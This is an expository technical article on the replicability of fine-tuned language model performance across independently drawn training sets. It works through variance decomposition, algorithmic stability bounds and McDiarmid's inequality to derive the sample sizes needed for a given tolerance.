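# Replicability of fine-tuned model performance on newly drawn training data: what stability and concentration bounds show

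## What it means for fine-tuned performance to replicate

Fine-tuning takes a model pre-trained on a large, general body of data and trains it further on a smaller set of examples of a particular task. Suppose two teams fine-tune the same pre-trained language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each team independently collects 6,000 labelled sentence pairs from the same source, and both run the same training code. One model scores 82.4% and the other 81.1%. Whether the result has replicated depends on how large a gap the teams will accept, and on how often larger gaps would occur if many pairs of teams repeated the process. Once we define exactly what should stay the same, learning theory can address this question through algorithmic stability, which limits how much a single training example can change the outcome, and concentration inequalities, which turn that limit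 into a probability.

### Risk, seed and training set

The source D is a probability distribution over inputs and their correct labels, and a team's training set S consists of n = 6,000 independent draws from D. A loss function scores one prediction against the correct label. The simplest loss for classification is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights in small steps to lower the average loss on S, usually with a smoother loss than this one, but the team wants a low average loss over all of D. That average is the trained model's population risk. Under the 0–1 loss, it is the error rate over all of D, so a difference of 0.01 in risk is one percentage point of true accuracy. Teams cannot compute the population risk exactly because they do not have all of D, so they measure accuracy on a finite test set instead.

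Training also uses random numbers to set the starting values of any newly added weights, to order the examples, and to choose which parts of the network to switch off at each step (a technique called dropout). "Seed" here means all the randomness in training other than the draw of examples.

Training on a set S with a seed r yields one model, whose population risk is f(S, r), or f(S) for short. The risk of a given model is a fixed number, but S is random, so f(S) is a random variable, and the two teams have two draws of it. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) treats benchmark scores in general the same way. It also counts the choice of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that are fixed before training, as a source of variation. The two teams in the example use the same hyperparameters. If each team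 tuned them on its own data, the variation from tuning would also contribute to the variation in f(S).

### The definition

Singh and Sorrell (2025), in *Sensitivity of Stability*, call a fine-tuning procedure ρ-replicable with tolerance ε if

Pr[ |f(S) − f(S′)| > ε ] ≤ ρ,

where S and S′ are independent training sets of size n from the same distribution. The tolerance ε is the largest difference that still counts as a replication, and ρ is the failure probability. With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, at most one pair of teams in twenty would end up with models more than a percentage point apart in true accuracy. Neither number means much alone, since any procedure can reach a low ρ if ε is generous enough.

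Singh and Sorrell write this probability over training sets only. Fine-tuning also depends on a random seed, so the probability has to range over seeds as well, with each team drawing its own. The definition is also weak. A procedure that ignored its data and returned the pre-trained model unchanged would satisfy it with ρ = 0 at every tolerance. The two models can also make different predictions, whereas the stricter notion of exact replicability requires them to be the same model.

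The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that have each obtained their own data. The committee chose these definitions because usage conflicted. In 2016, for example, the Association for Computing Machinery had used "replicability" for work that reuses the original authors' materials, which is nearly the reverse. Usage in machine learning remains unsettled. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers and sorted the work described by such terms into eight separate concerns.

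A result can be reproducible and still fail to replicate. If the first team publishes its data, code and seed, anyone can repeat the training and get the same model, apart from small numerical differences between machines. But repeating the training doesn't show what model a different 6,000 examples would have produced.

### Three causes of a difference

The teams can get different scores because they trained on different examples, used different seeds, and tested on a finite number of questions. The first two change the population risk itself, while the finite test set only adds error to the measurement of it.

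To separate the effect of the examples from that of the seed, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, use the law of total variance. They apply it to a network's prediction on a single input, but the identity holds equally for the risk:

Var(f) = Varₛ( Eᵣ[f] ) + Eₛ[ Varᵣ(f) ].

The data term, Varₛ(Eᵣ[f]), is the variance across training sets of the risk averaged over all possible seeds. The seed term, Eₛ[Varᵣ(f)], is the variance of the risk across seeds on one training set, averaged over training sets. Estimating both terms requires varying both the training set and the seed. For example, *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) crosses three independent data draws with eight training seeds and evaluates each trained model more than once. The more common experiment, which reruns one dataset under several seeds, takes fewer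 resources but cannot measure the data term.

The labels "data" and "seed" are a little too neat, as a small example shows. Take two training sets, A and B, and two seeds, 1 and 2. Let the risk be 20% for A with seed 1 and for B with seed 2, and 22% for the other two combinations. Averaged over seeds, both training sets have a risk of 21%, so the data term is zero and the formula charges all the variance to the seed. Had the formula conditioned on the seed first, it would have charged everything to the data. In truth the variance comes from the combination. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, found exactly this ambiguity in a simplified regression model, where a spike in variance seemed to come from sampling or from initialization depending on the order of conditioning. Their remedy is a symmetric split into three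 parts:

Var(f) = V(data) + V(seed) + V(interaction).

V(data) is the data term from before, V(seed) is the variance across seeds of the risk averaged over training sets, and V(interaction) is the rest of the total variance. The seed term of the two-part formula equals V(seed) + V(interaction). This also helps explain why Bouthillier and colleagues, who varied one source at a time while holding the others fixed, caution that variances measured this way do not add up to the total.

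The three-part version shows which parts of the variance each comparison can detect. If the teams use separate data and separate seeds, the variance of the difference between their risks is twice the sum of all three parts. If they use a common seed, V(seed) cancels but the interaction stays. If they share the data and change only the seed, V(data) cancels, which is the part a replication on fresh data is meant to reveal.

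The test set comes on top. On m independent test questions, the number of errors made by a model with error rate f follows a binomial distribution, so the measured error rate has variance f(1 − f)/m around the true one. When each run has its own fresh test set, the variance of the reported score is therefore

Var(f) + E[ f(1 − f) ]/m.

If a model has 80% accuracy, the choice of test questions alone gives its score a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 0.4 points with 10,000. When two teams test equally good models on separate 1,000-question sets, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the 1.3-point gap in the opening example would not be evidence of a difference in risk.

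Testing two models on the same questions reduces the noise in their difference, because a hard question tends to count against both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) therefore uses the variance of the question-by-question difference between the models. If two equally accurate models differ in correctness on 10% of 1,000 shared questions, the noise in their difference falls from 1.8 points to 1.0. The paper also separates out the measurement noise that arises when a language model picks its answers partly at random and may answer the same question differently the next time.

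### From a standard deviation to a failure probability

Papers usually report run-to-run variation as a standard deviation, σ. If σ is the standard deviation of the population risk over fresh training sets and fresh seeds, it converts into ρ under one assumption. The two risks f(S) and f(S′) are independent and have the same mean, so their difference has mean zero and variance 2σ². If the risks are roughly normal, so is the difference, and

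ρ = 2Φ( −ε / (√2 σ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Without any assumption about shape, Chebyshev's inequality still guarantees that ρ is at most 2σ²/ε². For a tolerance of one percentage point the two calculations give:

| σ (percentage points) | ρ if risks are normal | Guaranteed upper limit for any shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04% | 8% |
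| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | none |
| 2 | 72% | none |

Because of the factor √2, about one pair of teams in six would fail to replicate even if σ were half the tolerance. To bring ρ down to 5% at a tolerance of one point, σ has to be about 0.36 points or less. Measured values fall on both sides of that. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that, over five runs differing only in seed, the variance in accuracy ranged from 0.07 on one language task to 18.22 on another. These correspond to standard deviations of about 0.26 and 4.3 points.

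The σ in the formula refers to population risk, and a σ computed from test scores is usually too large. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, proves that the variance of test-set error across runs, averaged over possible test sets, is never smaller than the variance of the true error. Jordan also fine-tuned the smaller version of the language model BERT 1,000 times with different seeds and found that the standard deviation of error was 0.80 points on the test set but an estimated 0.21 points on the whole distribution. With a one-point tolerance, the normal formula gives a failure probability of 38% for a σ of 0.80 and less than 0.1% for a σ of 0.21.

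The assumption of normality is the weaker one, because fine-tuning sometimes fails. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, count a run as failed if it ends no more accurate than a classifier that always gives the most common answer, and they observed both failed and successful runs on the same data. A mixture of this kind has a long tail or two peaks. More recent models can fail too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one configuration of a large language model three times, changing only the seed, and obtained scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, for which the normal formula gives ρ = 87% at a one-point tolerance. They attribute the pattern to occasional failure. If one run in three does fail, and runs of the same kind land within a point of each other, then two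 runs disagree only when exactly one of them fails, which has a probability of 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 44%. Three runs cannot establish the failure rate, but they show how much ρ depends on the shape of the distribution.

A normal distribution can also give too low a value for ρ. On the hardest test case in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, about 40% of runs had a success rate near 0.09 and 60% had one near 0.80. The evidence for two peaks comes from ten seeds and is suggestive. A two-component mixture fits clearly better than a single component, but the formal test for more than one peak gives p = 0.07. With these two peaks, two runs land on different peaks 48% of the time, and then differ by more than even a very lenient tolerance of 50 points. A normal distribution with the same variance would put ρ at only 31% for that tolerance. For distributions like this, it makes more sense to treat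 the chance that a run succeeds and the spread among successful runs as separate quantities, as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) does.

All of these calculations require repeated runs. A team that has spent its budget on 6,000 labels and one fine-tuning run has a single draw of f(S), estimated on a test set, and can't measure spread from one draw. Extrapolating from runs on less data is also risky. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, trained small regression networks on 50 independent training sets at each of nine sizes and found that for some methods the variance of the score rose to a peak at intermediate sizes before it fell. Those networks were not fine-tuned language models, but the result shows that more data does not always make performance steadier. The remaining question is what a team can guarantee about ρ before it retrains anything, knowing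 only n and the properties of its training procedure.

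## Algorithmic stability: how much one training example can change the result

The two teams' training sets, S and S′, may have no example in common, but we can turn S into S′ by replacing one example at a time, in n = 6,000 steps. If no single replacement can change the population risk by more than c, then f(S) and f(S′) differ by at most nc. This bound is usually too loose to be useful because it allows for all 6,000 changes going in the same direction. Because random changes mostly cancel, McDiarmid's inequality can bound the typical difference by a quantity of order c√n. Both bounds depend on c, the largest effect of one example, which the theory of algorithmic stability provides ways to bound.

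### Uniform stability

Write A(S) for the model that a training procedure A produces from S = (z₁, …, zₙ), where each z is an input with its label, and ℓ(A(S), z) for that model's loss on a test point z. Let Sⁱ be the set S with its i-th example replaced by some other example z′. The uniform stability of the procedure is

γ = sup | ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z) |,

where the supremum (the least upper bound) runs over all training sets S, positions i, replacements z′ and test points z. The seed is the same in both runs, so γ measures only the effect of the data.

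*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) introduced this notion to bound the generalization gap, the difference between a model's population risk and its average loss on its training set. The paper defines stability by removing a training example instead of replacing it. Replacing an example is equivalent to removing one and adding another, so a procedure with stability β under removal has γ ≤ 2β.

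The supremum over S covers every possible training set, including 5,999 copies of one sentence pair plus a single different pair. The replacement z′ may be mislabelled nonsense, and z may be a test point that the source D almost never produces. Because D doesn't appear in the definition, one can prove a value of γ from the training procedure alone. However, a single very unlikely combination of S, z′ and z can make γ large.

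### Risk sensitivity

The definition of performance replicability involves only the population risk, so a weaker property is enough. The risk sensitivity of a procedure is

c = sup | f(S) − f(Sⁱ) |,

with the supremum over S, i and z′. There is no supremum over test points, because the risk already averages over them. That c is never larger than γ takes one line to prove:

| f(S) − f(Sⁱ) | = | E_z[ ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z) ] | ≤ E_z | ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z) | ≤ γ.

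Both inequalities can be very loose. The first prevents gains on some test points from offsetting losses on others, and the second replaces the average test point with the worst one.

*Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation* (Kearns and Ron, 1997) uses an example for another purpose that also shows how far apart c and γ can be. There is only one input, a fair coin decides its label each time, and the procedure predicts the majority label of its training set. When the training labels are evenly split, replacing one example can reverse the prediction, so γ = 1 under the 0–1 loss. But either prediction is wrong half the time, so the risk is always 50%, c = 0, and performance replicates perfectly.

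A small c doesn't make the risk easy to estimate, however. Kearns and Ron studied the leave-one-out estimate, which retrains the model n times, each time without one example, and tests it on the missing one. If the labels split exactly 3,000 to 3,000, removing any example leaves a majority for the opposite label, and the estimated error is 100% instead of 50%. With 6,000 examples, this happens about 1% of the time. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Cross-Validation via Loss Stability* (Kumar, Lokshtanov and colleagues, 2013) describes a related problem with k-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into k parts and tests on each in turn. The paper constructs a procedure with c = 0 for which averaging over more parts hardly steadies the estimate.

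If the coin is biased so that the label is positive 60% of the time, the risk is 40% when the model predicts "positive" and 60% when it predicts "negative". Replacing one example in an evenly split training set can therefore change the risk by 20 percentage points, so c = 0.2 at every n. But the probability of drawing 6,000 labels without a positive majority is below 10⁻⁵⁰. Although risk sensitivity ignores unusual test points, it still depends on training sets that are too improbable to occur in practice.

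### From nearest neighbours to weaker notions

The earliest stability results concerned averages rather than worst cases. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new input by a vote among the k training examples closest to it. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, proved that the mean squared difference between this classifier's error and its leave-one-out estimate is at most a constant divided by n. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, then bounded the probability of a large difference.

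Both results rest on the fact that deleting a training example can change the prediction for a new input only if that example was one of the input's k nearest neighbours. All n examples are equally likely to be among them, so the probability of a change is at most k/n. For two classes, Devroye and Wagner reduced this bound to 4√k/(√(2π) n), because one missing vote matters only when the vote is close. With k = 25 and n = 6,000, the two bounds are 0.42% and 0.13%. Both apply to the average over random training sets and test points. Kearns and Ron later named this kind of stability "hypothesis stability", and Bousquet and Elisseeff defined it as a bound on the average change in loss.

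Kearns and Ron argued that even this requirement is too strong for many procedures. Suppose two very different models have almost the same population risk. A procedure that minimizes training error may select one of them and then, after a few more examples, select the other, which changes its predictions a lot but hardly changes its risk. Kearns and Ron therefore defined error stability, which limits only the change in risk, and only with high probability over the training set. They had in mind procedures such as neural network training, where runs on the same sample can reach different minima because their starting points are random.

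Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, worked out a family of conditions that may fail for a small fraction δ of training sets and replacements. The biased coin satisfies such a condition with δ of the order of 10⁻⁵⁰, since the prediction never changes outside that fraction. Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio (2005), in *Stability Results in Learning Theory*, used the root-mean-square change in risk, which they call expected-error stability. The main notions differ in how they treat test points and in which training sets they cover:

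| Training sets | Largest change at any test point | Average size of change over test points | Change in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | uniform stability γ | uniform L1 stability | risk sensitivity c |
| All but a small fraction | weak hypothesis stability | weak L1 stability | weak error stability |
| On average | – | hypothesis stability | expected-error stability |

The conditions get weaker from left to right and, for bounded losses, from top to bottom. A bound in one of the lower rows does not limit c. For example, suppose the single-nearest-neighbour rule is trained on 5,999 examples in a remote corner of the input space and one example that is the nearest neighbour of almost every test point. Relabelling that one example changes the prediction for almost every test point, so c can be close to 1 even though the average change is of order 1/n. Bousquet and Elisseeff remark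 that hypothesis stability implies error stability, but this example shows that the implication fails under their definition, which requires error stability to hold for every training set. The lower rows still give guarantees about replicability, but these are weaker or more complicated than those from a bound on c.

### Accuracy and the 0–1 loss

Uniform stability is nearly useless for accuracy. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that under the 0–1 loss, γ can only be 0 or 1 for a deterministic procedure whose models output a class rather than a score. If replacing one training example changes any prediction, the loss for that input and one of its possible labels changes by exactly 1, so γ = 1. If no replacement ever changes a prediction, we can go from any training set to any other, one example at a time, without changing the classifier. Kutin and Niyogi conclude that a procedure with γ <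 1 must return the same classifier whatever the data. Even choosing the better of two fixed classifiers has γ = 1.

Allowing rare exceptions doesn't always help. In another of Kutin and Niyogi's examples, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and every input above an unknown threshold has a positive label. The procedure places its threshold between the highest negative and the lowest positive training example, at a position that depends on the average of the training inputs. Almost any replacement changes that average and so moves the threshold slightly. This reverses the prediction for some input, so the largest change in loss is 1 for nearly every training set. But the new threshold usually stays in the same gap between two neighbouring examples, and then predictions change only within that gap. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, the gap has an average width of about 2/n, or 0.03%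 of all inputs when n = 6,000.

For accuracy, then, the useful quantity is the share of test points whose correctness changes:

q = sup Pr_z[ exactly one of A(S) and A(Sⁱ) is correct on z ],

with the supremum over S, i and z′. This is uniform L1 stability for the 0–1 loss, and c ≤ q by the first inequality in the proof above. Suppose that, out of every 10,000 test points, a replacement turns 30 right answers into wrong ones and 26 wrong answers into right ones. The share of changed points is 0.56%, but the risk moves by only 0.04 percentage points. A switch from one wrong answer to another counts towards neither.

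Bousquet and Elisseeff replaced the 0–1 loss with a smoother one. Many classifiers compute a score and predict the class from its sign. The smoothed loss is 1 when the sign is wrong, and falls linearly to 0 as the score moves a distance τ to the correct side. If replacing an example never changes a score by more than b, this loss never changes by more than b/τ. The smoothed loss is always at least as large as the 0–1 loss, so an upper bound on its average is also an upper bound on the error rate. That is enough for a generalization guarantee, but replicability also requires a limit on how much the error rate varies between models, and limiting the variation in smoothed risk doesn't provide one. Two models can have the same smoothed risk and different error rates, because one makes more mistakes and the other gives more correct answers with low scores.

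Stable scores do lead to stable accuracy if few test points lie near the decision boundary. When no score moves by more than b, a prediction can change only if its original score was within b of zero. If the density of scores near zero is at most p for every model the procedure can produce, then q ≤ 2pb. So if b is of order 1/n, the limit on the change in accuracy is too. Unlike γ, p depends on the data distribution, so the training procedure alone no longer determines the guarantee.

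### A stability constant derived in full

The best-known procedure with a provable γ of order 1/n is regularized convex learning. It covers a simple form of fine-tuning, in which the pre-trained network stays frozen and training adjusts only a linear layer with weights w on top of it. The derivation needs two properties of the loss:

- The loss ℓ(w, z) is convex in w, so a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph.
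- It is L-Lipschitz: |ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w′, z)| ≤ L‖w − w′‖ for every z, so moving the weights a given distance changes the loss by at most L times that distance.

The usual logistic loss has both properties if the vector of features that the frozen network computes never has a length greater than L. Training finds the exact minimum of

F_S(w) = (1/n) Σⱼ ℓ(w, zⱼ) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The last term is the regularizer, which penalizes large weights, and λ > 0 sets its strength. Let w be the minimizer for S and w′ the minimizer for Sⁱ.

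**Step 1: the regularizer makes the minimum sharp.** The average loss is convex, and the regularizer adds a curvature of λ in every direction. F_S is therefore strongly convex, which means that it rises at least as fast as a parabola on moving away from its minimum. The same holds for the objective on Sⁱ:

F_S(w′) − F_S(w) ≥ (λ/2)‖w − w′‖²,
F_Sⁱ(w) − F_Sⁱ(w′) ≥ (λ/2)‖w − w′‖².

**Step 2: the two objectives differ in only one example.** In the sum of these two inequalities, the regularizers and the n − 1 shared examples cancel on the left-hand side, leaving

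(1/n)[ ℓ(w′, zᵢ) − ℓ(w, zᵢ) + ℓ(w, z′) − ℓ(w′, z′) ] ≥ λ‖w − w′‖².

**Step 3: one example can pull only so hard.** By the Lipschitz property, each of the two differences in the bracket is at most L‖w − w′‖. Hence λ‖w − w′‖² ≤ (2L/n)‖w − w′‖, and dividing by λ‖w − w′‖ gives

‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2L/(λn).

If w = w′, there is nothing to prove.

**Step 4: from weights to losses.** Applying the Lipschitz property once more, this time at an arbitrary test point, gives

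γ ≤ 2L²/(λn).

Since c ≤ γ, the scaled sensitivity κ = nc is at most 2L²/λ, whatever the value of n.

Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem gives the same constant once we convert from removing an example to replacing one, and from their regularizer λ‖w‖² to (λ/2)‖w‖². Dekel and Nguyen's lecture notes, *Algorithmic Stability* (2011), give a constant twice as large because they divide the loss by n − 1 after removing an example, which slightly changes the weight of each remaining example.

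No better constant is possible in general. Let w be a single number, let z be +1 or −1, and let the loss be −Lzw. The minimizer is w = Lz̄/λ, where z̄ is the average of the training values. Replacing a +1 with a −1 changes z̄ by 2/n, w by 2L/(λn), and the loss at any test point by exactly 2L²/(λn). The risk changes by |E[z]| times that amount. If +1 and −1 are equally common in D, E[z] is zero, so c is zero even though γ equals its upper bound.

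The bound's usefulness depends on λ. With L = 1 and n = 6,000, a regularizer of λ = 1 gives κ ≤ 2 and a change in loss of at most 0.0003 per example. With λ = 0.01, κ can be as large as 200 and the change as large as 0.033. With λ = 0.0001, the limit is 3.3 per example, which is useless because a logistic classifier with all its weights at zero has a loss of only 0.69. But a strong regularizer keeps the weights close to zero and may prevent the model from fitting the task. In fine-tuning, it makes more sense to penalize the distance from the pre-trained weights w₀, using (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖². The proof stays the same, and as λ grows, the result approaches the pre-trained model regardless of the training data.

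Without the regularizer, step 1 fails. Convexity alone gives only F_S(w′) − F_S(w) ≥ 0, which doesn't limit how far w′ can be from w. In the one-number example, set λ to zero and restrict w to the interval from −1 to 1. The minimizer is then +1 if the sum of the training values is positive and −1 if it is negative. When the sum is close to zero, replacing one example can move the minimizer from one end of the interval to the other, which changes the loss at every test point by 2L, no matter how large n is. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues also show in *Stochastic Convex Optimization* that for some convex problems, minimizing the average training loss can fail to find a good model even though other methods succeed.

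Step 1 also requires the loss to be convex and training to reach the exact minimum. Without convexity, the loss surface can have several valleys, and w and w′ may lie in different ones. Fine-tuning all the weights of a neural network satisfies neither condition, so stability bounds for it have to be derived from the steps of gradient descent instead.

### Why influence of order 1/n needs a proof

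If n numbers lie between 0 and 1, replacing one of them changes their mean by at most 1/n, or 1/6,000 for 6,000 examples. Some other summaries can change much more. If 3,000 of the numbers are 0 and 2,999 are 1, replacing a single 0 with a 1 moves the median from 0 to 1.

Training may minimize an average over examples, but the trained model is not itself an average of them. Rakhlin and colleagues show that if the loss lies between 0 and M, removing one example changes the lowest achievable average training loss by at most M/(n − 1). This bound does not limit how much the model that achieves the lowest loss can change. In the unregularized one-number example, replacing one example changes the lowest training loss by at most 2L/n but can move the minimizer from one end of the interval to the other. A nearly constant training loss across datasets is therefore no evidence that the population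 risk is equally stable.

Rates slower than 1/n also occur in simple procedures. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, studied classifiers in which training examples vote with weights that depend on their distance from the new input. For a broad class of these rules, their bound on the probability that one more example reverses a decision is of order 1/√n. A majority vote over fair coin flips shows why. With 6,000 labels and a fixed rule for ties, the vote is close enough for one replacement to matter in roughly 2% of training sets. A random replacement reverses the prediction in a quarter of those cases, or about 0.5% of the time overall. This is about thirty times 1/n, and the ratio grows with √n.

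The general guarantee for procedures that minimize training error is weaker still. Kearns and Ron's bound on the change in risk is of order √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. For d = 10 and n = 6,000, their formula gives a 95% probability that removing one example changes the risk by at most 48 percentage points. The bound is loose because it is derived only from how close both risks are to the lowest that any available classifier can reach, not from the fact that the two training sets share all but one example.

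So the equation c = κ/n only defines κ, and showing that κ stays bounded as n grows takes a separate proof. The proof above shows this for regularized convex learning. For the biased coin, κ is 0.2n, which is 1,200 at n = 6,000 and doubles when the data doubles. The growth rate of κ matters because a typical difference of order c√n equals κ/√n, which shrinks with more data only if κ grows more slowly than √n.

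## McDiarmid's inequality and the sample sizes it implies

In 1989 Colin McDiarmid published an inequality for functions of many independent inputs, none of which can change the result much by itself. When the inputs are training examples and the function is the population risk f(S), the inequality bounds the failure probability ρ in terms of the risk sensitivity c and the sample size n. We can then solve for the number of examples needed for a given tolerance.

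### The inequality and its two conditions

Let F be a real-valued function of n random inputs X₁, …, Xₙ. The inequality has two conditions:

- The inputs are independent. They don't need to be numbers or to share a distribution.
- F has bounded differences: replacing the i-th input while keeping the others fixed never changes F by more than a constant cᵢ.

Under these conditions, for every t > 0,

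Pr[ F − E[F] ≥ t ] ≤ exp( −2t² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²) ).

Applying this to −F gives the same bound on the probability that F falls t or more below its mean. Zhao states both versions in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*.

For fine-tuning, the inputs are the n training examples, and F is the population risk f(S) with the seed held fixed. The examples are independent by assumption. The second condition holds with every cᵢ equal to c, because that is how we defined risk sensitivity. The sum of squares is nc², and adding the probabilities of a large deviation in either direction gives

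Pr[ |f(S) − E[f]| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp( −2t² / (nc²) ).

Learning theory often applies McDiarmid's inequality to quantities whose bounded differences follow directly from their definition. In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) prove the inequality in a form that the proof checker Lean verifies, then apply it to the largest gap between sample average and true average over a whole family of functions. If the functions take values between −b and b, replacing one data point changes that gap by at most 2b/n, because each sample average divides by n. For the population risk of a trained model, a small bound c on the effect of replacing one data point has to come from a stability proof.

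### Revealing the examples one at a time

The standard proof, which Younes (2025), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, gives in full, reveals the training examples one by one and follows the expected risk as it changes. Before we see any example, the expected risk is E[f]. After we have seen the first k examples, it is the conditional mean

Mₖ = E[ f(S) | z₁, …, zₖ ],

which averages over all the values that the remaining n − k examples might take. Since M₀ = E[f] and Mₙ = f(S), the total deviation is a sum of n revisions:

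f(S) − E[f] = (M₁ − M₀) + (M₂ − M₁) + … + (Mₙ − Mₙ₋₁).

Given the examples already seen, the next revision to the conditional mean has mean zero, so the sequence of conditional means is a martingale. *McDiarmid's Inequality* (Hsu, 2024) starts from the same conditional means.

Each revision also stays within an interval of length c. With the first k − 1 examples fixed, the k-th can take different values, say z and z′. Because the examples are independent, the choice between z and z′ doesn't change the distribution of the later ones, so both conditional means average over the same continuations. For any one continuation, the two training sets differ in a single example and their risks differ by at most c, so the averages also differ by at most c. If the sentence pairs instead came in batches from the same document, seeing the first pair of a batch would give information about the rest, and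 one revision could be much larger than c.

Hoeffding's lemma converts the length of the interval into a bound on an exponential average. If X has mean zero and stays within an interval of length c, then for every s > 0

E[ e^{sX} ] ≤ e^{s²c²/8}.

The 8 comes from bounding the second derivative of the logarithm of the left-hand side. That second derivative is the variance of a reweighted version of X, which is at most c²/4 because the variable lies in an interval of length c. The logarithm and its slope are both zero at s = 0, so integrating the bound twice shows that the logarithm is at most s²c²/8.

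Applying the lemma to the last revision, then to the one before it, and so on back to the first, multiplies n such factors:

E[ e^{s(f − E[f])} ] ≤ e^{s²nc²/8}.

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative variable exceeds a given level with a probability of at most its mean divided by that level. Hence

Pr[ f − E[f] ≥ t ] ≤ exp( −st + s²nc²/8 ).

The right-hand side is smallest at s = 4t/(nc²), where the exponent is −4t²/(nc²) + 2t²/(nc²) = −2t²/(nc²). This is McDiarmid's bound.

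The proof uses the length of the interval that contains each revision. In 1,000 fair coin flips, for example, replacing one flip changes the fraction of heads by at most c = 0.001. Revealing one flip moves the expected fraction up or down by 0.0005, so the interval has length c. If we used only the fact that no revision is larger than c, the interval would have length 2c, the exponent would be a quarter as large, and every sample size below would be four times as large.

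Esposito, Vandenbroucque and Gastpar (2026), in *Distribution-Dependent Improvements of McDiarmid's Inequality via Rényi Divergence*, recall a second proof, due to Marton, which doesn't use a martingale. It shows that if we draw the training sets from a different distribution, whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original is K, the mean of the risk f changes by at most c√(nK/2). If we restrict the original distribution to training sets whose risk is at least t above the mean, and these have total probability p, then the divergence is ln(1/p) and the mean of f rises by at least t. So t ≤ c√(n ln(1/p)/2), which rearranges to p ≤ exp(−2t²/(nc²)).

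### From one training set to two

Replicability compares two models with each other, not one model with the mean. Singh and Sorrell get from one to the other by splitting the tolerance. If f(S) and f(S′) differ by more than ε, at least one of them must be more than ε/2 from their common mean. Each has a probability of at most 2 exp(−2(ε/2)²/(nc²)) of being that far away, and adding the two probabilities gives

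Pr[ |f(S) − f(S′)| > ε ] ≤ 4 exp( −ε² / (2nc²) ).

A better bound comes from applying McDiarmid's inequality once, to the difference itself. The function f(S) − f(S′) has 2n independent inputs, the examples in S and those in S′. Replacing any one of them changes only one of the two risks, by at most c, so the sum of squares is 2nc². The mean of the difference is zero because both training sets come from the same distribution. Therefore

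Pr[ |f(S) − f(S′)| > ε ] ≤ 2 exp( −2ε² / (2nc²) ) = 2 exp( −ε² / (nc²) ).

The exponent is twice as large and the factor in front is half as large as when the tolerance is split. Splitting gives a looser bound because it allows for both risks being ε/2 away from the mean in opposite directions, while two independent deviations usually partly cancel or differ in size.

Both bounds assume that the teams share a seed. If c is a valid limit for every seed, the seed they share can itself be random. With separate seeds, the mean risk may differ between the two, and the difference no longer has mean zero. We can handle this by treating each team's seed as one more independent input. Suppose that changing the seed, with the training set fixed, never changes the risk by more than c₀. The bound becomes

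Pr[ |f(S) − f(S′)| > ε ] ≤ 2 exp( −ε² / (nc² + c₀²) ).

More data can shrink nc² but may not change c₀. For ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, c₀ must be below 0.01/√(ln 40), or about 0.0052, however large n is. The failed runs that Mosbach and colleagues observed would put c₀ well above this limit. The sample sizes below therefore apply only to teams that share a seed, or to risks averaged over all seeds.

### How many examples the bound requires

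Substituting c = κ/n, where κ is the scaled sensitivity, turns nc² into κ²/n. The sharper bound is then 2 exp(−nε²/κ²). Setting this to at most ρ and solving for n gives

n ≥ κ² ln(2/ρ) / ε².

For ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, ln(2/0.05) = ln 40 = 3.689, and dividing by ε² = 0.0001 gives 36,889 examples when κ = 1. The split-tolerance bound leads to n ≥ 2κ² ln(4/ρ)/ε². Since ln(4/0.05) = ln 80 = 4.382, this gives 87,641 examples, or 2.4 times as many. The appendix of Singh and Sorrell's paper has ln(2/ρ) in this formula, which would give about 74,000, but their bound implies ln(4/ρ).

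The table also shows how strong the regularizer in the previous section must be to guarantee each value of κ, using the limit κ ≤ 2L²/λ with L = 1.

| Scaled sensitivity κ | Regularizer λ that guarantees it | Examples needed, sharper bound | Examples needed, split tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 369 | 877 |
| 1 | 2 | 36,889 | 87,641 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 3.7 million | 8.8 million |
| 200 | 0.01 | 1.5 billion | 3.5 billion |

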